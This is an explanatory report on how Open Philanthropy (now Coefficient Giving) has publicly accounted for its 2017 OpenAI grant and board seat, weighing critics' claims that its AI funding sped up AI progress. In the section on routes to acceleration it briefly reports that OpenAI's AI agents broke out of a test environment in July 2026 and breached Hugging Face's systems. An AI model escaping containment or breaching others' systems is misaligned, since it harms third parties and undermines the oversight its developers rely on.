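# How Open Philanthropy has publicly accounted for grants linked to AI acceleration

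## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and why do critics link it to faster AI?

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose causes, look for people and groups who work on them, and recommend grants. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, pay for most of those grants. The grants have funded malaria nets, farm animal welfare, housing policy, pandemic preparedness and, since 2015, work on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

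Critics say that some of Open Philanthropy's AI funding also caused AI acceleration, meaning that more capable AI arrived sooner than it otherwise would have, whether or not anyone wanted that. They repeatedly cite a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and the number of advisers, staff and grantees who founded or joined AI companies. They also often point to the more recent departure of staff from Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, to found a company named Mechanize. A funder facing such criticism could publish a retrospective account, meaning a public statement of what a grant led to, good and bad, and what the funder learned and changed. To judge whether the organisation's leaders have done so, it helps to know who made the decisions and what they had said in advance about explaining them.

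### Whose money it is and who decides

In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz were starting a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted advice on how to give well. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, they met the staff of GiveWell, a group that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, and together they set up GiveWell Labs to look at any cause anywhere in the world. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 as a limited liability company, which let it back ventures other than American public charities.

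Good Ventures never hired its own staff. For most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate grants work for a company that makes none, and the money comes from a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation or Good Ventures. This formal separation is limited in practice, since Tuna chairs the company's board and Moskovitz sits on it.

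Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a "recommended" grant was one that a staff investigator had proposed and that he and Tuna had approved. If the same rule held in early 2017, the two of them approved the OpenAI grant. Tuna has since described her part in the AI work as mostly one of trust. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalled that her heart was in global health, that she did not at first fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI, and that she relied on those closest to the subject. Karnofsky is therefore best placed to explain the early AI grants.

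Open Philanthropy had directed nearly $1 billion in total by late 2019, and its giving has grown quickly since. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the figure for 2025 alone at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026 the total since 2014 stood at about $7 billion, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and the organisation was on track to give $2 billion that year, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Its largest grant ever, which Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August, pays for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The $30 million was about 3% of everything the organisation had directed by the end of 2019, though it looks small beside the later totals.

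When the founders chose the organisation's old name, Open Philanthropy, in 2014, "open" meant both openness to many causes and unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. In 2025, the communications director wrote that this "radical transparency" had not scaled well as the organisation grew. She said openness was still one of its values, but no longer the central one.

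### The people who speak for it

Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. From 2021 he was co-chief executive with Alexander Berger. Karnofsky oversaw grants on AI safety and biosecurity while Berger oversaw global health, according to the organisation's entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the resources available. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would step down to become Director of AI Strategy. He left in April 2024. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Any comments he has made about the early AI grants since then come from an employee of a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models.

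Berger has been with the project since 2011 and has run it alone since July 2023. He came to the AI programme late. In 2026 he told the news outlet Semafor, as TNW reported, that he had at first been sceptical of the focus on AI but now thinks those early bets have aged well. They were mostly other people's decisions, which may make it easier for him to be candid about them, although he also has an institution to protect.

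Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he led until 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Dustin Moskovitz*. He sits on Coefficient Giving's board and, with Tuna, is its main funder. Tuna was its president in 2023 and now chairs the board.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky explained the organisation's attitude to risk in an essay, *Hits-Based Giving*, which Coefficient Giving dates to April 2016. By analogy with venture capital, he argued that a few enormous successes account for most of the good a funder does and make up for many failed projects. He wrote that the organisation was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. In its own summary, Open Philanthropy added that it would sometimes bet against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion, with little clear evidence in support.

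In his example, one $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both have the same expected value, because a tenth of 5,000 is 500, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe grant.

This makes the funder hard to judge from outside. If each grant has a 90% chance of coming to nothing, ten unrelated grants will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), even if the funder chose each one well. A critic can therefore infer very little about the funder's judgment from a single failure. The funder learns slowly for the same reason. Berger, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, acknowledged that high-risk grants involve a "lack of learning and adjustment over time", but thought a large enough potential gain could outweigh it.

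Karnofsky's example leaves out the possibility of harm, since the worst either grant can do is save no one. If the riskier grant also had a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 lives saved to zero. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, but a philanthropist can do damage far larger than the grant, and other people bear it. So "most of our grants fail" doesn't answer the complaint that a grant sped up a dangerous technology, because that complaint is about harm rather than wasted money.

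Readers of the policy have tended to miss this distinction. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, which proposes a study, paraphrased the policy as a framework in which 90% of grants "have zero impact". This overstates what Karnofsky wrote, since he gave a level of risk he would tolerate and made no forecast for the whole portfolio. The paraphrase also leaves out grants that do harm. Karnofsky advised staff to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to ask how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. He also noted that his historical examples of hits, such as the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, showed how large an effect could be without settling whether it was good. By his method, someone should have asked before the OpenAI grant how it might do harm, and a retrospective account could compare that answer with what happened.

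Karnofsky also wrote in the essay that the organisation did not expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing. He worried that staff would avoid good but complicated grants if they had to think about how to defend them publicly, so he had staff argue for a grant internally, and once the decision-makers had approved it, other staff turned the internal case into something fit to publish. A public grant page from those years is therefore a later version of the reasoning, and a risk missing from it does not prove that nobody considered that risk. Karnofsky nevertheless promised that readers would be able to understand the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process behind a decision, so it is fair to hold the organisation to that standard.

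He also declined to put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest. The people whose judgement he valued most were often his friends, and he thought the organisation would lose some of its best ideas if it shut them out. His safeguards were to disclose such ties to the decision-makers and to seek out people who disagreed. This adds a further difficulty for outsiders, because in a small field the same people may advise on a grant, receive it and later start a company.

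### Three routes from a safety grant to faster AI

Open Philanthropy's case for funding AI safety starts with a market failure. Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that frontier companies benefit immediately from more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others, so competition leads them to spend too little on safety. Very few critics dispute this, but they argue that a grant meant to fix the problem can also intensify the competition, and in quite different ways.

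A developer can use grant money to hire researchers and buy computing power, and the funder's good name may help it recruit staff or raise more. OpenAI received its $30 million as general support, which a grantee may spend on anything it does. How much this mattered depends on what would have happened without the grant. Funding could still have this effect today, because Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will donate to the foundation any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. This addresses the suspicion that the funder might profit from an AI boom, but it doesn't affect what a company does with the capital.

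Critics point to the Open Philanthropy advisers, staff and grantees who founded or joined AI companies, Karnofsky among them. People who learn to study the flaws of a large model also learn a good deal about how to build one, and a funder that pays for training and introductions cannot control where they go next. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy began supporting what became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which has trained hundreds of people in full-time research fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks. Berger reported that over 80% of them went on to work in AI safety and security, some at leading AI companies. That is good evidence that the programme feeds its intended field, but it is little evidence about acceleration, because the figure doesn't separate safety researchers at frontier companies from those at universities or show what the remaining fifth or so do.

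Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Open Philanthropy is part of the same movement, but that alone does not show that these people owe their careers to its grants. A critic would have to trace individual careers to establish that.

**Measurement.** A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that measures what an AI model can do. Safety researchers want benchmarks so that governments and the public can anticipate what AI will be able to do. Developers want them because a reliable test shows where a model falls short and gives engineers something to optimise. Epoch AI is the example here, for both its measurement work and what its staff did next. They measured and forecast AI progress before some of them left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Tuna named "increasing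 visibility into what frontier systems can actually do" as one of three aims of the current AI programme, which includes tests of dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and biological research. The organisation therefore still funds measurement, and any argument about Epoch AI also applies to its current grants.

These routes would be hard to close without giving up much of the benefit. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, to which Coefficient Giving had awarded about $36.6 million the previous November, and whose chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises, as TNW reported. Redwood could do this because it had skilled people whom a frontier company trusted, and critics worry about that same closeness.

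### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Open Philanthropy begins to fund work on risks from advanced AI.
- **2016:** Karnofsky publishes *Hits-Based Giving* in April. The organisation makes AI risk a high priority.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI and, in June, separates from GiveWell.
- **2019:** It begins to support the training programme that becomes MATS.
- **2021:** Berger becomes co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
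- **July 2023:** Berger becomes sole chief executive, and Karnofsky becomes Director of AI Strategy.
- **April 2024:** Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy.
- **2025:** Karnofsky joins Anthropic. Former Epoch AI staff found Mechanize.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **March 2026:** Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025.
- **September 2026:** Coefficient Giving is seeking founders for new AI safety initiatives through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*.
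- **October 2026:** The Against Malaria Foundation announces that it will receive the equity from Coefficient Giving's investments in AI and biosecurity companies.

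## What would a full account of the OpenAI grant contain, and was one published?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a page explaining why it was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years and how it would later judge the result. The grant period ended in 2020, and no renewal or published review from that year or since was found. Open Philanthropy had by then changed its general policy on reviewing grants, which could explain the lack of a review, but the reasons it gave for the change don't fit this grant very well.

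### The grant page of March 2017

Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded in 2015. Good Ventures recorded the same grant terms and wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". So the funder knew from the start that it was giving unrestricted money to an organisation that mostly worked on making AI more capable.

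Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably beneficial in itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to play a role in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. This makes the grant hard for outsiders to evaluate. They can read the papers that come out of an ordinary research grant, but here Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence over OpenAI's board and staff, and most of the evidence for such influence is in private conversations.

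The hope of influence also largely explains the grant's size. Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants on AI risk in 2017, as Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, and $30 million of that was the OpenAI grant. Three grants for technical safety research, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, totaled $6.5 million, less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy committed to its partnership with OpenAI. That split may have been right, since the field was small and may not have been able to absorb much more. But a full account would have to cover what else the $30 million could have done.

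Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties on the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The disclosure followed the policy in *Hits-Based Giving*. The ties may have helped Open Philanthropy understand OpenAI better than other funders could, and the disclosure doesn't show that they distorted the decision. But they gave Karnofsky, who knew the most about the grant and would be the natural author of any review, the most reason to think well of the people involved.

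Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (Magnuson, 2022) quotes the two questions Open Philanthropy meant to ask at that point: whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI", and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

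These are good questions because they are specific enough to answer and Open Philanthropy wrote them down before it knew how things would turn out. Neither mentions acceleration by name, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether OpenAI was a positive force overall without counting any harm it did by speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy joined the questions with "and/or", which left open whether a good answer to one would be enough. The answers could easily differ, since OpenAI might have become a force for good without Karnofsky's help, or he might have improved an organisation that was still harmful on balance.

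In the passage Magnuson quoted, Open Philanthropy promised to carry out reviews but did not promise to publish them. The expectation that it would publish them came from its general practice at the time.

### What became of the reviews

That practice was already changing when Open Philanthropy made the grant. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) still hoped for a world where philanthropists discuss their "results and mistakes publicly". But in the same post, Open Philanthropy announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it would still do so for many. It thought it could get similar benefits by explaining its major choices and the thinking behind them. The OpenAI grant was an obvious candidate for a detailed write-up by that standard, and Open Philanthropy published one in 2017.

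The larger change came a year after the grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that Open Philanthropy had at first assumed it would carry out and publish an in-depth review of each grant, but no longer planned to. Staff would instead phone grantees about every six months and keep internal notes on what they learned. Davis reasoned from hits-based giving that, because a single failure is such weak evidence about the funder's judgement, studying each grant closely is mostly wasted effort.

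This is reasonable for a portfolio of small bets, but the OpenAI grant was three quarters of a year's spending on AI risk and came with a board seat. Critics also worry that it did harm, rather than that it achieved nothing. Davis did allow for exceptions. Open Philanthropy would prioritize sharing publicly when this was especially informative, as with "unusually clear or large lessons and impact". It would also keep a short process for renewals, in which the investigator answered the questions highlighted in the original investigation and scored the original predictions.

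Two of Davis's examples show what Open Philanthropy could publish when it chose to. The first was a grant for a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, which placed 58 people against a goal of 150. Davis said that American farmers had been less interested than expected, that the visa process had been worse, and that staff had decided not to renew the grant. A footnote added that two of the farms later secured 59 visas without the programme, so Open Philanthropy might have stopped too early. The second example was $3 million for campaigns against battery cages, which won pledges from over 200 companies. Davis added that much or all of this success may have been inevitable once the first companies had pledged, which happened before the funding arrived. No published discussion of the counterfactual was found for the $30 million OpenAI grant.

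Open Philanthropy's annual reviews show some effort to look back, but contain nothing about OpenAI after the first one. During 2017 it completed an internal "portfolio review" of its AI risk grants, covering impact, lessons and future expectations, and Karnofsky wrote that it might publish a summary later. No summary was found. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that, by spring 2019, Open Philanthropy had not published summaries of its portfolio reviews for other causes either, but had asked Davis to build an impact evaluation team that could assess such reviews with some independence.

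The three years ended, and the review of the OpenAI grant fell due, at about the time Open Philanthropy published its next annual review, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, in May 2020. In it, Karnofsky reported that the new team had finished one major case study and had several shorter ones in progress. These were internal, and many were unsuitable for publication because they drew on frank conversations with grantees and others. They covered cases where Open Philanthropy thought its funding had "plausibly led to significant impact". Davis had defined impact as making the world better or worse, so a harmful grant could in principle qualify, but a team that starts from apparent successes is not very likely to pick one. Impact evaluation might have produced the review of the OpenAI grant, but a year later Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy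 had "temporarily deprioritized" it because of staff changes and a greater need to find new causes.

In July 2022, Magnuson searched Open Philanthropy's website and the EA Forum for the review and found neither it nor any later grant to OpenAI. Magnuson guessed from this that Open Philanthropy had not found OpenAI to be a significant positive force, but admitted that this was speculation. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that OpenAI had set up a limited-profit company in 2019 and could now raise money elsewhere, so another grant would have been poor value whatever Open Philanthropy thought of OpenAI. If nobody was considering a renewal, the in-depth review meant to inform one may never have happened.

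Both explanations fit the record, and the absence of a renewal doesn't show which is correct. Magnuson also asked what had happened to the terms of a grant to a non-profit once the non-profit had created a company with investors. If Open Philanthropy paid the grant in yearly instalments from 2017, the last $10 million was due around the time OpenAI changed its structure, and Open Philanthropy had an occasion to ask whether the original case for the grant still held. No reply to Magnuson from its staff was found.

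Later records are no fuller. Good Ventures' entry for the grant gives the benefits that Open Philanthropy expected in 2017 but no results. In 2025 Open Philanthropy still kept a public list of 28 notable lessons, including one on how Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk and another on how accurate the staff's predictions had been, but none was about the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky has answered questions about the grant in interviews, but those answers don't replace the review that Open Philanthropy had planned.

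### What critics wanted to know

Without a review, people outside Open Philanthropy tried to work out the grant's effects themselves. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked EA Forum readers what would have happened had OpenAI and other developers not received such funding. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy also funded, called the OpenAI grant quite likely the best it had ever made. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and that OpenAI had put more weight on alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend, as a result. Nick Laing objected that both the grant page and Greenblatt's defence had left out the most important possible harm, that the grant had helped speed up a dangerous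 race.

Laing suggested that even a 0.001% contribution to the speed of the race could make the grant harmful. Greenblatt replied that speeding up the race by 0.001% would be an "amazingly good trade" for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but also thought the true speed-up was much larger. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% increase in focus, though a decent counterargument might change Laing's mind.

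Greenblatt thought that the money itself had made very little difference, and that the larger effect came from people in the effective altruism movement who went to work at OpenAI. They may have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The grant could have encouraged them to join by acting as an endorsement, although Greenblatt did not think it was why most of them worked there.

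If the grant accounted for 5% of the effect of those people, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have brought advanced AI forward by between nine days and about eight weeks. Laing's threshold for calling the grant harmful, 0.1%, is less than four days over a ten-year race. So on Greenblatt's estimates the grant could well have exceeded that threshold, though Greenblatt still thought it excellent. They disagreed about how much a few weeks of delay are worth compared with a more careful OpenAI, and about how much the grant affected either. Open Philanthropy is better placed than anyone to give evidence on the second question, because it knows what Karnofsky did on the board.

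The same discussion shows why benefits need checking some years later. One commenter thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, to be used over four years, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would be about 300 times larger by 2027, and the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it. OpenAI disbanded the team concerned in May 2024.

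Stephen Fowler began a much angrier thread that year on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Fowler argued that OpenAI was plainly putting more capable AI ahead of safety, and that this was predictable because private companies very rarely turn down profit and power. Fowler also thought that decision makers have nothing at stake if they face no consequences for terrible decisions. Fowler concluded that the people involved in recommending the grant should no longer take part in decisions about AI safety, and that independent outsiders might need to reassess other major decisions those people had been involved in.

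Part of this argument is unconvincing. OpenAI was a non-profit in March 2017 and created its limited-profit company two years later, so it is not obvious that Open Philanthropy should have predicted how an ordinary company would behave. One bad result is also weak evidence about someone's judgement. But Fowler's request for outside review is based on the close ties between the people who made the grant and those who received it, so neither objection affects it.

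A commenter in the thread replied that a blameless post-mortem would teach more than assigning fault. A post-mortem is a review of how a decision or event went wrong, written so that others can learn from it. In a blameless post-mortem, a common practice in software engineering, reviewers assume that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for flaws in the process that allowed the mistake. The case for this approach is that people who expect punishment hide things, and that a review that ends by removing someone may leave the faulty process in place for their successor.

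This is a good argument against Fowler's penalties, but not against a review. It also leaves room for people to use "blameless" to mean that nobody examines the decision, or that only the decision makers do. Air accident investigators avoid this by working independently of the airline, while still aiming to prevent the next crash rather than punish the pilot. A funder could similarly let outsiders investigate and promise not to use their findings to dismiss anyone.

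### Five tests for a retrospective account

The following tests are the author's own synthesis of the 2017 questions, Davis's policy and the criticisms above. Neither Open Philanthropy nor its critics have proposed them as a set. An account could meet them all without concluding that the grant was a mistake, and it could be spread across several letters, interviews and posts.

1. It answers the questions set beforehand. For OpenAI this means saying whether the organisation became a significant positive force and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement helped. A funder that chooses its measure of success afterwards can nearly always find one that the grant meets.

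2. It counts harms as well as benefits, and holds both to the same standard of proof. Moskovitz has argued that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. If that is a reason to discount the harm, then the account must also ask which of OpenAI's safety measures would have happened anyway. An account can fairly treat the money and the board seat differently, but it should say so and give reasons.

3. Outsiders can check its evidence. Useful evidence would include predictions written down in 2017, dated decisions that Karnofsky changed or tried to change, and the views of others who were there. A director owes a board some confidentiality, and grantees speak more freely in private, so this cannot mean publishing everything. An independent reviewer could read the private material under a non-disclosure agreement and publish a judgement, which would meet the test in part.

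4. It says what should have been done differently, given what people could have known at the time. Open Philanthropy might have made a smaller grant, restricted the money to safety research, or made later instalments depend on conditions. An account that defends the original decision can still pass if it explains why such alternatives were worse. A general remark that some grants have unintended consequences does not pass, because it would be equally true of any grant.

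5. It names a change in practice that follows from the lesson. Davis distinguished an "update", which is news about how one grant is going, from a "lesson", which changes the investigator's model of how to give well. A lesson about the OpenAI grant should therefore show up somewhere else, for instance in new conditions on funding for AI companies or a different rule about staff with personal ties to a grantee. The order and the reason both matter here. Open Philanthropy has changed a great deal since 2017 simply because it has grown, and a change it would have made anyway is not evidence that it learned anything from OpenAI.

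## What has Holden Karnofsky said about the OpenAI grant and the board seat?

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy when it recommended the OpenAI grant, then sat on OpenAI's board for about four years. His fullest public answer on the subject found for this report takes up less than three and a half minutes of a nearly two-hour interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*.

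Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about the risk that some of his giving might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI as an example other people had raised. Karnofsky spent much of his answer on grantmaking in general. The show notes list the question of whether he regrets the grant, but Patel didn't ask him that.

Karnofsky spoke of Sam Bankman-Fried as a current donor, so the interview probably took place before Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022. If so, Karnofsky was judging OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, its first mass-market product, at the end of that month, and a year before its board tried to remove its chief executive.

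### What he told Patel

Karnofsky first explained how Open Philanthropy handled possible harm. It tried to make grants whose expected benefits exceeded their expected downsides, and leaned a little towards caution. Before making a large grant or entering a new cause, staff would work hard to understand the downsides, and would generally go ahead if the benefits still looked larger. He most wanted to avoid entering a field on a badly mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake. He did not aim to avoid all harm, because he thought anything a funder does has unintended side effects.

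That is a reasonable standard, and a review could apply it to the OpenAI grant by asking what homework Open Philanthropy did in early 2017 on whether its money might speed up AI. Nick Laing complained that the grant page left out this possible harm. Karnofsky did not tell Patel whether anyone had considered it.

Karnofsky described the critics' view that OpenAI has done harm by advancing AI and adding to the hype around it, which leaves less time to prepare. He agreed that faster AI is bad for this reason, all else being equal, but he didn't think it was the only consideration. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the matter "highly debatable".

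He gave two fairly specific reasons for his view. He said OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would otherwise have been doing similar work. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, which made the grant "a completely different thing" from OpenAI's overall effect on the world. He added that OpenAI had done "a number of good things" and set "some important precedents", and that taking part in its decisions had brought benefits, but he gave no examples of any of these.

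The first reason is a weaker defence of the grant than it looks, because it compares a world with OpenAI to a world with some other company in its place. The relevant comparison is to OpenAI without the $30 million and without Karnofsky on its board.

The distinction between the grant and the company is sound, but it means the main evidence is what happened on the board, and Karnofsky told Patel almost nothing about that.

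The precedents Karnofsky had in mind may include promises like those in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, sent it to Elon Musk for comment in April 2018, shortly before OpenAI published it and while Karnofsky was a director. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, includes the text. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It also expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons. But the Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that working on policy and safety alone would not be enough. Anyone who credits the grant with the Charter's safeguards should also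 ask whether it contributed to this commitment.

Karnofsky's conclusion about the grant is unclear, though he did not call it a mistake. In the transcript he says he doesn't regard it as "one of the better grants we've made" and then adds "not one of the worse ones", which makes little sense. He may have meant that it was one of the better grants, with a stray "don't" in the transcript, or that it was neither among the better nor among the worse. The first reading fits the context better, because he went straight on to say "but certainly" some of Open Philanthropy's other work had not worked out.

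Karnofsky's account does not fully answer either of the two questions Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017. Denying that OpenAI is a negative force is a weaker claim than saying it is a significant positive one, and "there were benefits" gives little detail about whether Open Philanthropy's involvement helped. Karnofsky does better at counting harms as well as benefits, since he stated the main harm plainly. But he did not estimate how much the grant had contributed to it, so a listener can't tell why he thought the benefits were larger.

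### What he did on the board

Karnofsky told Patel that the seat was for "a few years", so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He does not appear to have described any particular decisions he influenced. The best evidence comes from the emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI's leaders and Musk, then its co-chair, agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, according to OpenAI (2024). The talks broke down in September, when Musk wanted majority ownership and control. On 22 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of Altman's views. Altman had told her that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and that Karnofsky had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed.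 Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, more than three times the original grant.

The email is Zilis's summary of Altman's account of what Karnofsky said. Altman was then arguing that OpenAI could remain a non-profit, so he had some reason to make donors sound generous, and the $100 million may have been Altman's own guess. But if the email is roughly right, Karnofsky objected to the most important change in OpenAI's history within about six months of the grant and considered paying a great deal to prevent it. That would be much better evidence that he was an active director than anything he told Patel.

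It isn't evidence that he succeeded. OpenAI dropped the for-profit plan that autumn, but the quarrel with Musk explains this well enough. Eighteen months later it created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns, to 100 times their money for the first investors. Altman's draft announcement of March 2019 listed Karnofsky as one of eight directors of the non-profit that would control the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

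No record was found of how Karnofsky voted on the new structure. He may have opposed it and lost, or the need for computing power may have changed his mind. He may also have helped to win the limits on investors, which would be an achievement and a good answer to Magnuson's question about what became of a grant to a non-profit. All of these fit the public evidence, and only Karnofsky or another director could say which is true. An account that passed the test of checkable evidence would include at least some of this information, and what outsiders have learned so far came out only because Musk sued.

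### Helen Toner and the removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, joined the board the same year. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and some commentators have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her as his replacement. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy appears to have commented publicly on her appointment. No known document shows that she represented Open Philanthropy on the board, so "Open Philanthropy's seat" is at best a loose description after 2021.

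In November 2023 four directors removed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Sutskever later testified that the three outside directors had asked him for a memo, and that he wrote them one of 52 pages accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

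The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

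In her first interview, Toner said Altman's dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). The distinction may matter less than it seems, since outside directors can't oversee safety at a company if they don't believe its chief executive. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, she testified that OpenAI routinely didn't tell directors about major developments and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Musk's lawyers used her testimony and Sutskever's to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), but the jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*).

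ChatGPT came out after Karnofsky had left the board, and directors may have known more when OpenAI employed about 100 people. Still, a funder that buys a board seat to gain influence relies on the company to tell its directors what it is doing. Toner's testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI later did not keep its directors informed, and Karnofsky could say whether this was already a problem when he was a director.

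### Was losing the seat the real mistake?

Some people in AI safety think that the grant was defensible and that the mistake was letting the board seat go. They see $30 million as a low price for a vote at what became a leading AI company, especially one that a non-profit controlled. At the start of 2023, roughly half of OpenAI's directors seemed sympathetic to concerns about AI safety, and a year later none did. They were surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep the seat, although they wondered whether losing it had been inevitable.

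I found no reply from Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy to this criticism. His description of the seat as lasting "a few years" suggests a possible reply, that Open Philanthropy can hardly be blamed for losing a seat it never expected to keep. The grant ran out in 2020, and Karnofsky stayed on the board into 2021. But if the seat was always temporary, Open Philanthropy was betting that influence in OpenAI's early years would shape what OpenAI did later, when far more money was at stake. A retrospective account would still have to address whether it did.

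The events of November 2023 also weaken the critics' case. Four directors acting together could not keep Altman out for a week, so one more vote for safety would probably not have changed much. Experience might have helped. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced", and Karnofsky had spent four years as a director there by 2021. It is impossible to know whether he would have handled the matter better, and his marriage ruled him out of serving on the board anyway.

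The narrower criticism that those involved could have foreseen that Karnofsky's position might become awkward is harder to answer, because they all knew in 2017 that he was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher. Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to nominate a successor, or put forward a director with fewer personal ties from the start. No record was found that it did either.

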